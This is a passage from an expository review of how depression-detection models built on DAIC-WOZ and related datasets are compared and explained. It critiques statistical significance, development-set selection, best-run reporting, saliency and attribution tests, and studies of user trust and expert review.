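One model can be better than another even when the intervals around their scores overlap. Both models are tested on the same people, so a sample with many easy cases raises both scores. Counting the people for whom only one model is right is more informative. If the models were equally good, each would have an even chance of being the right one for any of these people.

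The table applies this idea to two made-up comparisons and two real ones. The last column gives the probability that two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven, in either direction.

| Comparison | Only new model right | Only old model right | Both right or both wrong | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up example with few disagreements | 5 | 0 | 42 | 0.06 |
| Made-up example with many disagreements | 10 | 5 | 32 | 0.30 |
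| Kang and colleagues: words and timing (new), words alone (old) | 10 | 8 | 27 | 0.81 |
| Kang and colleagues: words and timing (new), timing alone (old) | 2 | 0 | 43 | 0.50 |

In both made-up examples, the new model classifies five more people correctly than the old one. Neither result is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, even though the new model's accuracy might be 81% against 70%, which would look impressive in a paper. The example in which the models disagree about more people is much weaker evidence that the new model is better.

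The combined system classified two more people correctly than either of its parts did. Adding timing to words changed the predicted label of 18 people, or 40% of the test set, correcting ten mistakes and introducing eight new ones. An explanation of how timing helps would have to account for both the corrections and the new mistakes. Kang and colleagues describe the ordering of their models on the test set as indicative, not definitive.

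A larger test set would help, but researchers would need about 1,600 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in accuracy, if the models' true disagreement rate and accuracy gap match the observed values of about 40% and 4.4 percentage points. DAIC-WOZ has 189 people in total.

### A ranking that reverses

Watawana and colleagues tested two text models, a Longformer and a graph network that ignores word order, using only the participants' words. The graph network had a higher macro F1 than the Longformer on the 35 development interviews (0.85 versus 0.71) but a lower one on the 47 test interviews (0.59 versus 0.68).

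A gap of 0.09 on 47 people could easily be due to chance, so the data don't show whether single words or whole sentences reveal depression better. The development scores suggested that single words do, while the test scores suggested the opposite, and a researcher could have made a reasonable-sounding argument for either result.

Choosing a model's settings by its development-set score can produce such reversals. Watawana and colleagues tried several versions of the graph network, with different vocabularies, and two sizes of Longformer, and kept the version of each that scored highest on the development set. The highest of several uncertain scores tends to overstate how good the model is. Kang and colleagues' intervals imply a standard error of about 0.08 for macro F1 on a development set of this size. If ten equally good models had independent errors that large, the highest scorer would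 be about 0.12 above its true level on average. Versions of one model make many of the same mistakes, so the real effect is smaller and probably explains only part of the graph network's fall of 0.26. The network may also have learned words that happened to separate the groups in the training and development interviews.

Many published rankings are based on development-set scores. The organisers of the competition that used DAIC-WOZ originally withheld the test labels, and comparing models on the development set became a convention. Of the 66 studies of depression severity that Danylenko and Unold assessed, only 20 reported results on a held-out test set.

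### Tables that mix different tests

Scores in the same table may not come from the same test. Patapati (2024), in *Integrating Large Language Models into a Tri-Modal Architecture for Automated Depression Classification*, combined MFCCs, action units and GPT-4's judgement of the transcript. The system classified 40 of the 47 test interviews correctly (85%). Its accuracy was 91% in leave-one-subject-out testing, in which researchers train a model on all participants but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each participant.

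The paper's table comparing systems includes results from both the official split and leave-one-subject-out testing. For Muzammel and colleagues, another research group, it lists accuracies of 77% on the official split and 95% in leave-one-subject-out testing. This 18-point gap is larger than most gaps between rival systems in the table. Training on more people may explain some of it, because leave-one-subject-out testing trains on nearly the whole dataset, while the official split uses 107 interviews for training.

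Patapati's table also seems to swap precision and recall for the official split, listing a precision of 92.86% and a recall of 68.42%. The system found 13 of the 14 depressed people, so its recall was 92.86%. It also wrongly flagged six others, so its precision was 13 out of 19, or 68.42%. A reader who trusted the table would think that the system missed about a third of depressed people and rarely raised false alarms, and might look for a cue to explain that.

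Even the recordings can differ between studies of the same dataset. In DAIC-WOZ, Patapati found four interviews with transcripts out of sync with the audio, three with missing interviewer speech, two with long interruptions and another with a wrong label. Patapati corrected these problems by hand, whereas Kang and colleagues excluded the affected interviews.

### The best of several runs

Training is partly random, so a model rarely gets the same score when it is retrained. Of the 66 studies that Danylenko and Unold assessed, 54 relied on a single run.

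Zhang and colleagues trained MLlm-DR, their language model that scores questionnaire items and gives reasons, five times on E-DAIC with the same settings. The F1 scores varied widely (0.73, 0.67, 0.62, 0.63 and 0.79), with an average of 0.69. Their comparison with other systems uses the best run, which puts MLlm-DR ahead of MMCL (0.72) and HiQuE (0.70). With its average score, MLlm-DR would have come third, behind both. However, its error in PHQ-8 points, averaged across the five runs, was still lower than MMCL's (3.57 against 3.85), so MLlm-DR may have a real advantage in estimating severity. Confirming this would require repeated runs of MMCL too.

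The researchers conclude that the five runs confirm that the gains are stable and statistically meaningful, but this is hard to accept for F1, which varied by 0.17 between runs. Kang and colleagues found less variation in simpler models that keep the pretrained network fixed. Across random seeds, the standard deviation of macro F1 was 0.025 for their text classifier and 0.034 for their voice classifier. Even this smaller variation was close to the gain of 0.038 from combining words and timing.

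### Face models with nearly the same error

A further difficulty is that competing models usually differ in many ways at once, as the AVEC 2014 face models do. Moreno and colleagues tested eight networks while developing Expresso-AI and compared them with earlier systems. The table gives seven of the eight and the two best earlier systems. R3D applies its filters to space and time together, while R(2+1)D treats them separately. Kinetics and Moments in Time are collections of action videos used to train the networks before any training on depression data. Both error measures are in BDI-II points, on a scale from 0 to 63.

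| Model | Layers | Earlier training | Average error | Root mean square error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R3D | 18 | Kinetics-400 | 7.43 | 9.01 |
| R(2+1)D | 18 | Kinetics-400 | 6.82 | 8.64 |
| R3D | 101 | Kinetics-400 | 7.23 | 9.28 |
| R3D | 101 | Kinetics-700 | 7.00 | 8.90 |
| R3D | 101 | Kinetics-700 and Moments in Time | 6.70 | 8.69 |
| R(2+1)D | 50 | Kinetics-700 | 7.03 | 8.69 |
| R(2+1)D | 50 | Kinetics-700 and Moments in Time | 6.63 | 8.54 |
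| DepressNet | | | 6.60 | 8.88 |
| System by Jan and colleagues | | | 6.68 | 8.04 |

Moreno and colleagues chose to explain the best R(2+1)D network, whose heat maps highlighted headsets. They write that their models outperform earlier ones, but DepressNet's average error is 0.03 points lower than that of R(2+1)D. R(2+1)D has a root mean square error 0.34 points lower than DepressNet's, and the system by Jan and colleagues has a lower one than both.

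The order changes because the root mean square error gives large mistakes more weight. A model that is off by 7 points for everyone has an average error and a root mean square error of 7. A model that is off by 2 points for half the people and 11 for the other half has a lower average error, 6.5, but a higher root mean square error, 7.9. DepressNet's errors must therefore vary more in size than R(2+1)D's. A clinic might reasonably prefer either model, depending on how much harm a large mistake would do.

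None of these differences is clearly larger than chance would produce. The two error measures together imply that R(2+1)D's average error on the 100 test videos is uncertain by about 1.1 points in either direction. That assumes the videos are independent, but each participant recorded two, one for each task, so the true uncertainty is probably greater. Comparing two models' errors video by video would be more precise. The choice of network also favoured R(2+1)D slightly, because Moreno and colleagues used the development videos for training and picked their best network by its test score.

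Even if the video network were better than DepressNet, any one of several differences between them could explain the result. The video network can use facial movement, whereas DepressNet receives only single images, but the two also differ in architecture, pretraining and image preprocessing.

Comparisons within the table are more informative when only one thing changes. Adding Moments in Time lowered the average error by 0.30 points for R3D and 0.40 for R(2+1)D. With 18 layers and the same earlier training, R(2+1)D had an error 0.61 points lower than R3D's. These differences are many times larger than the gap between R(2+1)D and DepressNet, and none came from adding a behavioural cue to the input. They are also uncertain, because each model's error seems to come from a single trained network. The 18-layer R(2+1)D had a lower error than the 50-layer version trained on more kinds of action.

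### Gains that no saliency map can show

Researchers can compare a network's heat maps with and without the extra training on action videos to try to see what it learned. If the map were brighter around the mouth after the extra training, they might conclude that the network had improved by using smiles more.

For methods with the completeness property, the attributions for a recording *x* add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′), the difference between the model's scores for *x* and for a reference input *x*′. The error is |*f*(*x*) − *y*|, where *y* is the person's questionnaire score. Because the attributions are computed without *y*, they can't show whether a highlighted region moved the estimate closer to the truth or further away. A researcher could instead attribute the error, but a change in one region's share would still not show what the network had learned from that region.

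Accuracy can also improve while the attributions stay the same. For example, if a model overestimates everyone's severity by 3 points, further training might lower the constant *b* in its last layer by 3, which shrinks the errors. The scores of the recording and the reference both fall by 3, so neither their difference nor the attributions change.

Kang and colleagues improved the score of their WavLM-based voice classifier without changing the cues it used. When the classifier labelled people depressed at probabilities above 0.5, its macro F1 on the test set was 0.399. Raising the threshold to 0.65, a value they had chosen on the development set, increased macro F1 to 0.545, although the classifier's probabilities stayed the same.

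The researchers also tested a version of that classifier that averages the voice over each whole answer instead of each utterance, and it scored only 0.333. They suggest that averaging over long answers blurs brief changes in the voice that signal depression. But the 0.333 was at a threshold of 0.5, where the original classifier scored 0.399. About two thirds of the gap between the reported scores therefore came from the threshold, and the remaining 0.066 is small for a test with 45 people.

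One model may outperform another because it measures the same cue more accurately. Extra training on action videos, for example, might help a network recognise a smile in poor light or on a turned head. Explanations of both networks would then highlight the mouth, and the lower error would not point to a new sign of depression. Some gains also come from shortcuts, such as using the interviewer's questions or recognising speakers from the training data, which raise the score without improving how well the model detects depression.

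### How much the face, voice and words contribute

Some researchers give a coarser explanation by reporting how much each channel, such as video or audio, contributes. *Multimodal Interpretable Depression Analysis using Visual Physiological Audio and Textual Data* (Kumar, Misra and colleagues, 2025) describes MultiDepNet, which combines facial video, physiological signals, audio and text. The paper reports that the visual channel contributed most, at 37.88%, compared with the 25% each channel would contribute if all four contributed equally.

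The percentage comes from a method based on *MultiViz* (Liang, Lyu et al., 2022), a set of tools for examining models with several kinds of input. *MultiViz* measures importance within each channel with gradients, LIME or Shapley values. To get a share for a whole channel, a researcher has to combine the attributions of its parts, and the result depends on how they are combined. For example, if 600,000 pixel values have attributions of 0.0001 each and 50 words have 0.5 each, adding them gives video 60 and text 25, but averaging them makes a word 5,000 times as important as a pixel value.

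Such numbers measure influence on the model's output. Kumar and colleagues present the share as a contribution to performance, but a channel can change many scores and make most of them worse. Their figures are also averages over four datasets. MultiDepNet's average error of 5.64 combines two AVEC datasets, which use the 63-point BDI-II, with DAIC-WOZ and E-DAIC, which use the 24-point PHQ-8, so it can't be read as points on either scale. A model's average share for video could also hide large differences between datasets.

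Shares that sum to 100% also have no place for effects that depend on two channels together. Liang and colleagues define an interaction as whatever prevents a model from being written as a sum of separate functions:

*f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *g*₁(*x*₁) + *g*₂(*x*₂)

One method in MultiViz measures the interaction by subtracting the average effect of each channel:

interaction = *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) − (average over *x*₁) − (average over *x*₂) + (average over both)

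Suppose a model adds 10 points only if a person's voice is flat *and* their words are gloomy, and each sign occurs independently in half of the people. The average score is then 2.5. People with a flat voice average 5, as do people with gloomy words. A person with both signs scores 10, which consists of the overall average of 2.5, another 2.5 for the voice, 2.5 for the words and an interaction of 10 − 5 − 5 + 2.5 = 2.5 that belongs to neither channel alone. A pie chart of channels has to assign the interaction to one channel or split it between them.

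Whether such effects exist depends partly on the fusion method, the way a system combines its channels. A network that joins the channels' vectors and processes them further can learn interactions. Kang and colleagues used late fusion, which trains a separate classifier for each channel and takes a weighted average of their probabilities:

*P* = *w*₁*p*(voice) + *w*₂*p*(words) + *w*₃*p*(timing)

This formula has no interactions and anyone can read its weights, but they don't represent a fixed share for each channel. The table shows how the same voice classifier's weight changed with the fusion rule and the other channels. In the "tuned" rows, the researchers tried weights in steps of 0.1 and kept those that worked best on the development set.

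| Channels | Rule | Weight of voice | Macro F1, development | Macro F1, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice, words, timing | Equal | 0.33 | 0.710 | 0.545 |
| Voice, words | Tuned | 0.2 | 0.700 | 0.568 |
| Voice, timing | Tuned | 0.1 | 0.775 | 0.612 |
| Voice, words, timing | Tuned | 0 | 0.804 | 0.669 |

The voice classifier may have received a weight of zero because it duplicates what the timing measures already provide, or because it is too inaccurate to help on 33 development interviews. The voice may still contain signs of depression, and a better voice network might have received a different weight. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the weak result for voice may be specific to their classifier and participants.

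A larger weight also does not always mean more influence, because influence depends on how much a classifier's probabilities vary. If the voice classifier gave everyone a probability between 0.45 and 0.55, a weight of one third could move the final probability by only about 0.03. With the same weight, a text classifier whose probabilities ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 could move it by about 0.27.

Another common approach is ablation, which means removing a component and measuring how much performance drops. The size of the drop depends on which components remain. Adding timing to words raised Kang and colleagues' development score by 0.114, but adding words to timing raised it by only 0.058. Random variation can also be larger than the effect being measured. Zhang and colleagues report that removing voice and face from MLlm-DR lowered F1 on E-DAIC from 0.79 to 0.71. But 0.79 was the best of five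 runs, and the complete model's average was 0.69, slightly below 0.71. The ablation therefore gives no clear evidence that voice and face improved F1.

The dataset can matter more than either the model or the fusion method. Zhang and colleagues also used CMDC, a set of Chinese interviews with 26 depressed patients and 52 healthy people. Using only voice, their system had an F1 of 0.97 on CMDC and 0.43 on E-DAIC. They point out that the CMDC recordings are short answers to questions that match the questionnaire, while the E-DAIC interviews last about 20 minutes and cover a wider range of topics. Even if voice contributes most to a model's predictions on one dataset, it may not on the other.

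### Tracing an advantage to a cue

To explain why one model outperforms another, researchers have to experiment on both. They can begin by changing one component at a time while keeping everything else the same, including the people, the training procedure and the rule for choosing a threshold. Zhang and colleagues did this with the part of MLlm-DR that processes sound. With voice as the only input, the average error on CMDC was 6.28 points with spectrograms, 4.83 with WavLM and 3.26 with HuBERT.

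If repeated runs confirmed those results, HuBERT would be the cause of the improvement, but we still wouldn't know which cue was responsible. The researchers suggest that HuBERT captures more of the meaning of speech as well as its tone. If so, the "voice" channel could be doing better because it picks up words. One could test this by filtering the recordings until the words are unintelligible but the rhythm and loudness remain, and retraining the system with each speech model.

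Researchers can connect a model's advantage to a cue by removing that cue from both models and seeing whether the gap between them closes. Filtering is one example. In Expresso-AI, the extra action videos might have helped the network follow facial movement. Shuffling the frames of each clip would destroy the order of movements but keep every expression. The researchers could retrain both versions on shuffled clips, several times each, and compare the average errors. The numbers in this table are made up.

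| Training and test clips | Without extra videos | With extra videos | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 7.0 | 6.6 | 0.4 |
| Shuffled, outcome 1 | 7.3 | 7.2 | 0.1 |
| Shuffled, outcome 2 | 7.3 | 6.9 | 0.4 |

In outcome 1, removing the order of the frames eliminates three quarters of the advantage, so better use of movement is a likely explanation. In outcome 2, both networks get worse by the same amount, so movement helps both but doesn't explain why one is better. An attribution study of the better network alone could find that movement was important in either case.

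The method's result is a difference between two differences, so it is less certain than either gap, and with 100 videos only a large effect would be detectable. Retrained networks may also replace the missing cue with a related one. If people who smile less also look down more, a network retrained without smiles could use gaze instead, and the gap might remain even though smiles had caused it. Testing the original networks on altered clips avoids this substitution, but a network may then fail only because it was not trained on such clips.

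Researchers can also look at the people whom the models classify differently. In Kang and colleagues' test, adding timing corrected the predictions for ten people and made the predictions for eight others wrong. If the ten corrected predictions depended on unusually slow replies and the eight new errors did not, slow replies would be a promising explanation. With 18 people and 24 measures of timing, though, some measure would probably separate the two groups by chance. The researchers would have to name the cue in advance, or find it in these 18 people and test it on others.

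## Tests of explanations by deletion, agreement and human judgement

If an attribution method ranks someone's remarks about sleep as the most important part of an interview, deleting those remarks should change the classifier's score. Researchers call this check of faithfulness a deletion test. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) credits Jacovi and Goldberg with arguing that researchers can evaluate faithfulness, unlike plausibility, without human judges.

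### Deleting the highest-ranked parts

A deletion test has three steps:

1. Run the classifier on the whole recording and note the score.
2. Delete the *k* parts that the explanation ranks highest and run the classifier again.
3. Delete *k* parts at random instead, repeat this many times and average the change in the score.

Suppose a model predicts a severity of 14 from an interview with 100 answers. Without the ten highest-ranked answers, it predicts 9, and without ten random answers, it predicts 13 on average. Removing the highest-ranked answers lowers the score by five points instead of one, so they affect the prediction more than most answers do.

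An insertion test instead starts with the input hidden and restores the highest-ranked parts first, which should bring the original output back quickly. *Listening with Attention* (2026) applied both tests to speech-recognition networks and treats the results as indirect evidence of faithfulness, not proof.

Prakrankamanant and colleagues tested the attention weights of their interview models by deleting increasing shares of the sentences and measuring the error in the predicted depression score. On the Thai interviews, the error rose more when they deleted the sentences that had the most attention after masked training than when they deleted the ordinary model's top sentences or random ones. They found a similar pattern on DAIC-WOZ, where the models predicted the answer to a single PHQ-8 question about feeling depressed and hopeless.

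These results support the attention weights, but measuring the error tests them only indirectly. If the true score is 10 and deleting a sentence moves the prediction from 12 to 8, the error stays at 2 even though the sentence mattered. It is also unclear which model made the predictions in each comparison. If the model with masked training made all of them, its own attention weights would naturally be a better guide than another model's. Sentence length could also matter, because dropping ten long sentences removes more of an interview than dropping ten random ones. Deleting the same number of words at random would be a fairer control.

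A study of dementia had a less encouraging result. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]*, examined a language model that diagnoses people from transcripts of them describing a picture. The model fills in a blank at the end of the transcript with a word such as "healthy" or "dementia", and its accuracy was about 83% on 48 test speakers. Masking the words that integrated gradients ranked highest changed the predicted probability of dementia only slightly or in the wrong direction. Many of these words came from the picture task or from transcription conventions and had no clear connection with dementia.

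One of the two rankings in that study ignored whether a word raised or lowered the probability. Masking its top words removes evidence both for and against dementia, so the effects could cancel out even if the ranking were accurate. The other ranking included only words that supposedly supported a diagnosis of dementia, so a weak effect there is harder to explain by cancellation. Repetition can still hide a real effect. If someone mentions insomnia in three answers, deleting one of those answers may leave the score unchanged because the other two are enough to maintain it.

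### Inputs unlike anything in the training data

Critics of deletion tests object that the altered input is unlike anything the model was trained on. If a grey rectangle replaces the mouth, the score may change because the image is unusual, not because the mouth contained a cue. Random deletion controls for this only partly, because a face without a mouth probably differs more from the training data than a face with a patch missing from the background.

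The problem is worse for speech, because deleted sound is usually replaced with silence, which is itself a possible sign of depression. If a researcher mutes a cheerful five-second remark that had lowered the depression estimate, and the estimate then rises, the cause could be the missing cheerfulness or the added pause.

The objection applies less to Prakrankamanant and colleagues' second model, because it had learned to predict scores with some answers hidden. Another remedy is to retrain the model after deletion, as Hooker and colleagues did in 2019. They deleted the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image and trained a new network on what remained. Several popular attribution methods did no better than random rankings. But this test measures how much information the deleted pixels held about the label, and a retrained network may use different cues from the original.

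Replacing a detail with a realistic alternative avoids both problems. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) used a second language model to edit individual facts in questions, then compared the effect on the answers with the reasons the tested models gave. For one medical question, the patient's mental state on arrival had a relatively large effect on two models' answers, but their explanations often omitted it. A similar test for depression could change "I barely sleep" to "I sleep well" without changing the rest of the interview. If the score fell by several points and the written explanation had not mentioned sleep, the explanation would be incomplete.

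Researchers can also remove a whole type of input. In *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, Javadov and colleagues ask a model how much it depends on one type of input, then remove or restore that input and compare the result with the model's answer. They tested general-purpose models of images and text. Their protocol would suit depression systems such as MLlm-DR, which combines voice and face with words but learned to write reasons based on the words alone.

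### Randomising the weights

A saliency map should depend on what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested this on image networks by replacing the trained weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output backwards, and redrawing the maps. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but maps from guided backpropagation hardly did, although the network could no longer recognise anything. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals on their way back through the network, and its maps mostly trace edges in the image.

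Depression researchers have good reason to run this test, because eyes, eyebrows and lips have some of the strongest edges in a face. If a map from a randomised network also highlighted the eyes, the trained network's map would not be evidence that it had found a sign of depression there. There seems to be no published weight-randomisation test of a classifier that predicts depression from the face, voice or words, so this possibility has not been ruled out for most published heat maps.

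In one of the closest tests from clinical speech, Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde instead shuffled the diagnoses before training a probe on their dementia model's internal vectors. The probe's macro F1 fell from 0.80 to 0.47, so its original score did not come only from a flexible probe fitting noise. This check supports the probe but does not test the word attributions. Shen and colleagues, whose speech tasks were not clinical, shuffled the attributions themselves to measure how much two maps would agree by chance. For short slices of sound, LIME's maps from separately trained networks usually agreed barely more than shuffled maps did.

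Passing a randomisation test is only weak evidence that a map is accurate, because a map can change completely when the weights change and still give a poor account of what the trained weights do.

### Agreement between methods

Another check is to explain the same prediction with several methods and compare the results. In 2022, Krishna and colleagues found that popular methods often ranked features differently for the same prediction, which they called the "disagreement problem". The data scientists they interviewed had no principled way to decide which ranking to believe.

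The closest recent example in depression uses recordings of the brain's electrical activity instead of behaviour. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) used Kendall's tau to measure agreement between the feature rankings from different explanation methods. Integrated gradients and Grad-CAM agreed closely (0.93), and both agreed with a method that shuffles one feature at a time (0.89 and 0.87). DeepSHAP ranked the features noticeably differently.

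DeepSHAP's attributions were the most evenly spread across features, with the lowest Gini coefficient, 0.185. The study describes them as the most concentrated, but a Gini coefficient of 0 means that every feature has an equal share. When shares are nearly equal, small differences can change the order of the features, which may be why DeepSHAP's ranking differed from those of the other methods.

Explanation methods can also agree closely on which inputs matter overall but disagree on when they matter. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) explained a network that uses many sensors to detect brief arousals during sleep. DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP, which both use gradients and reference inputs, ranked the sensors in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.93. They agreed only moderately on which moments mattered, even for the most important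 sensors. Two explanations of a depression interview could agree that the voice mattered more than the face but highlight different answers.

Comparing explanation methods is useful mainly when they disagree. If two methods highlight different cues, at most one can give a complete account of the prediction, although both may be correct answers to different questions about it. Methods that highlight the same cue may both be misleading because they share an assumption, such as the same reference input.

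### Explanations and trust

Feng and Chaspari's pilot study of their vowel-based system tested how explanations affect the people who use them. The ten participants were all women, nine of them doctoral students, and most were studying psychology. Each judged four recordings from DAIC-WOZ in one of three conditions:

- Three participants had the audio and subtitles.
- Three also had the system's estimated probability of depression.
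- Four had the probability and both kinds of explanation, the plot of utterances and the highlighted spectrograms.

In a survey after all four recordings, people given the explanations reported more trust in the system than those given only the probability, but they also found it more complex and less consistent. They reported the lowest workload of the three groups, yet rated the system's overall usability the worst.

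The evidence on trust is mixed. Participants also rated the statement "I trusted the system" after each recording, and those ratings were higher without the explanations. Feng and Chaspari suggest that people need time to build trust in an unfamiliar interface. One group had three people and the other had four, so a single enthusiastic or sceptical participant could account for either result, and the researchers ran no significance tests. Their summary also describes trust with explanations as comparable to trust in the audio-only condition, but participants in that condition had no AI system to rate.

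The system's estimates were right for all four recordings, whose PHQ-8 scores were 3, 7, 12 and 16, so the study could not detect misplaced trust. The recordings also made the system look more accurate than it was, because it often made mistakes on the other development interviews. A study of misplaced trust would need recordings that the system gets wrong. Researchers could also give some participants an explanation taken from a different recording. If trust rose just as much, the presence of an explanation would matter more to users than its content.

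One participant commented that it was counterintuitive for the estimated probability to be about 0.65 while a speaker was discussing something positive. There is no contradiction, because the system has no access to the words, but the participant was judging the system by what the speaker said. Others wanted more practice with spectrograms before relying on them.

### Moments chosen by people and by a network

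Papadopoulou (2025), in *Salient moment detection for depression prediction*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared the moments that influence a network with those that influence human judges. The network used action units and sound from DAIC-WOZ and estimated the probability of depression for each 3.5-second segment, moving forward a tenth of a second at a time. A segment's saliency was the squared change in entropy, or uncertainty, from the segment before:

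saliency = (*H*ₜ − *H*ₜ₋₁)², where *H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

This formula can miss important moments. If the probability of depression jumps from 0.1 to 0.9, the prediction reverses but the entropy is 0.33 before and after, so the saliency is 0. A change from 0.5 to 0.9 counts as salient because the network becomes more certain.

Seventeen people without clinical training each watched six clips from a set of 30. Each clip lasted 8.5 seconds and combined the original voice with an animated face made of dots. Participants rated how likely the person was to be depressed, chose the moment that influenced them most and selected facial and vocal cues from a list. They were right in 68 of 102 judgements (67%).

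The moments people chose did not match the network's. Among correctly judged clips, people's choices fell on average about two seconds or more before the network's salient moment, a large gap in so short a clip. The gap was not significantly smaller when the network had classified its segment correctly. No clip showed a significant correlation between the network's saliency and the times people chose. Each clip had only three or four judges, who could set the time only in one-second steps, so the study could have missed a modest relationship.

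Papadopoulou nevertheless concludes that people and the network rely on similar cues. Participants described what they noticed at the network's salient moments and at moments they had chosen themselves. When the network was right, the two sets of descriptions were similar and included cues such as slow speech and a flat voice. However, the study compared them only by looking at charts, and what people noticed may differ from what the network used. A flat voice usually lasts for the whole clip, so people would report it at almost any moment. The network's 86% accuracy was also measured on its training data, so it is unclear whether its salient moments reflect depression or the particular speakers it was trained on.

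### Experts who rate explanations

Bao and colleagues had three experts rate 209 explanations of Reddit posts that their model had classified as showing a symptom. One expert considered 73% of the explanations relevant and clinically useful, another 53% and the third 77%. All three accepted 86 explanations and rejected 25, and they disagreed on the other 98.

Pairs of experts agreed on 69% of the explanations on average. They would have agreed on about 55% if they had assigned the same proportions of positive ratings at random, so their judgements were only moderately consistent. The instructions were also lenient, because an explanation with several phrases could pass if just one was relevant. Many sentences in a post about despair relate to a symptom, so including random sentences from the same posts would have helped show how much the model's selection added.

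A model can agree more closely with an expert about which sentences are relevant and still predict less accurately. In Prakrankamanant and colleagues' study, the top tenth of sentences selected by Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general-purpose language model, included 22% of the sentences the expert had marked as relevant, compared with 17% for the model with masked training. But Gemini's error in predicting the depressed-mood score was more than twice that of the model with masked training (1.08 against 0.48).

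The word "faithful" can be confusing because it sometimes means that an explanation matches the text, rather than how the model reached its answer. *A Gold Standard Dataset and Evaluation Framework for Depression Detection and Explanation* (2025) scores language models' explanations for faithfulness to the evidence in a post, and uses another language model to rate their clarity and logic. An explanation can score well on these measures even if it has nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

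### Sixteen confident errors

To examine DepressLLM's mistakes, Moon and colleagues selected 16 people for whom the version with written explanations was at least 95% confident but disagreed with the PHQ-9. For this analysis, they counted a score of 5 or more as depressed, which includes people with mild symptoms. Two psychiatrists assessed each case from the person's account of a happy and a painful memory.

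| PHQ-9 label | DepressLLM's prediction | Both psychiatrists agreed with DepressLLM | Psychiatrists disagreed with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not depressed | Depressed | 10 | 2 |
| Depressed | Not depressed | 2 | 2 |

Both psychiatrists agreed with the model's prediction in 12 cases, and they never both rejected it. Moon and colleagues take this as a sign that confident predictions may sometimes reflect a person's condition better than the questionnaire does.

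Faulty labels plausibly explain some of the errors, and reviewing a good model's most confident mistakes is a sensible way to find such labels. The model and both psychiatrists considered ten people depressed despite their low questionnaire scores. For four of them, the reviewers suggested specific reasons for the low score, such as poor awareness of their own mood or distress expressed as physical symptoms.

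The model's explanations may also have influenced the psychiatrists. They commented on its reasoning, so they had evidently read it, perhaps before forming their own opinions. They also helped design the study. All 16 cases were errors, so there is no comparison with cases in which the model and the questionnaire agreed.

The reviewers' comments also suggest that the accounts may have sounded depressed whether or not the speakers were. Everyone had been asked to describe a painful memory. In five of the ten cases, the reviewers sided with the model even though they noted that the person's current mood was unclear or that the model had given too much weight to distressing words. One of these people had talked about a son who had died. A psychiatrist and a language model reading the same sad story can make the same mistake, so their agreement does not prove that the PHQ-9 was wrong.

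*EviDial* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of both faulty labels and missing information. The study used three language models to judge whether interview transcripts contained enough evidence about particular symptoms, and combined their judgements statistically. Of 2,744 person-symptom pairs, 468 had sufficient evidence that the symptom was present. In 100 of these, the person's official score for the symptom was 0. At least 59 of the 100 came from Chinese psychiatric interviews scored on the Hamilton scale, so such conflicts are not limited to self-report questionnaires. However, the language models could also have misjudged the evidence.

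Missing evidence was far more common. In E-DAIC, 1.9% of the combinations had sufficient evidence. When Xu and colleagues tested three other language models with several kinds of prompt, between 69% and 97% of the predictions that matched the official label lacked sufficient support in the transcript. These figures are partly a product of the method, which never found enough evidence that a symptom was absent and so counted every correct "no symptom" prediction as unsupported. But even when the person did have the symptom, 76% of the combinations lacked sufficient evidence. A confident explanation of a prediction made without sufficient evidence overstates what the transcript shows.

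A different experiment could distinguish between these explanations for DepressLLM's 16 errors. Psychiatrists from outside the project would read correctly and incorrectly classified accounts, without the labels or the model's output, and record their judgements. They would then read an explanation, which in half of the cases would argue against the model's prediction. If they changed their minds about equally often after either kind of explanation, the explanations would be persuasive whether or not they were right. A full diagnostic interview with each person who gave an account would show how often the questionnaire had been wrong.
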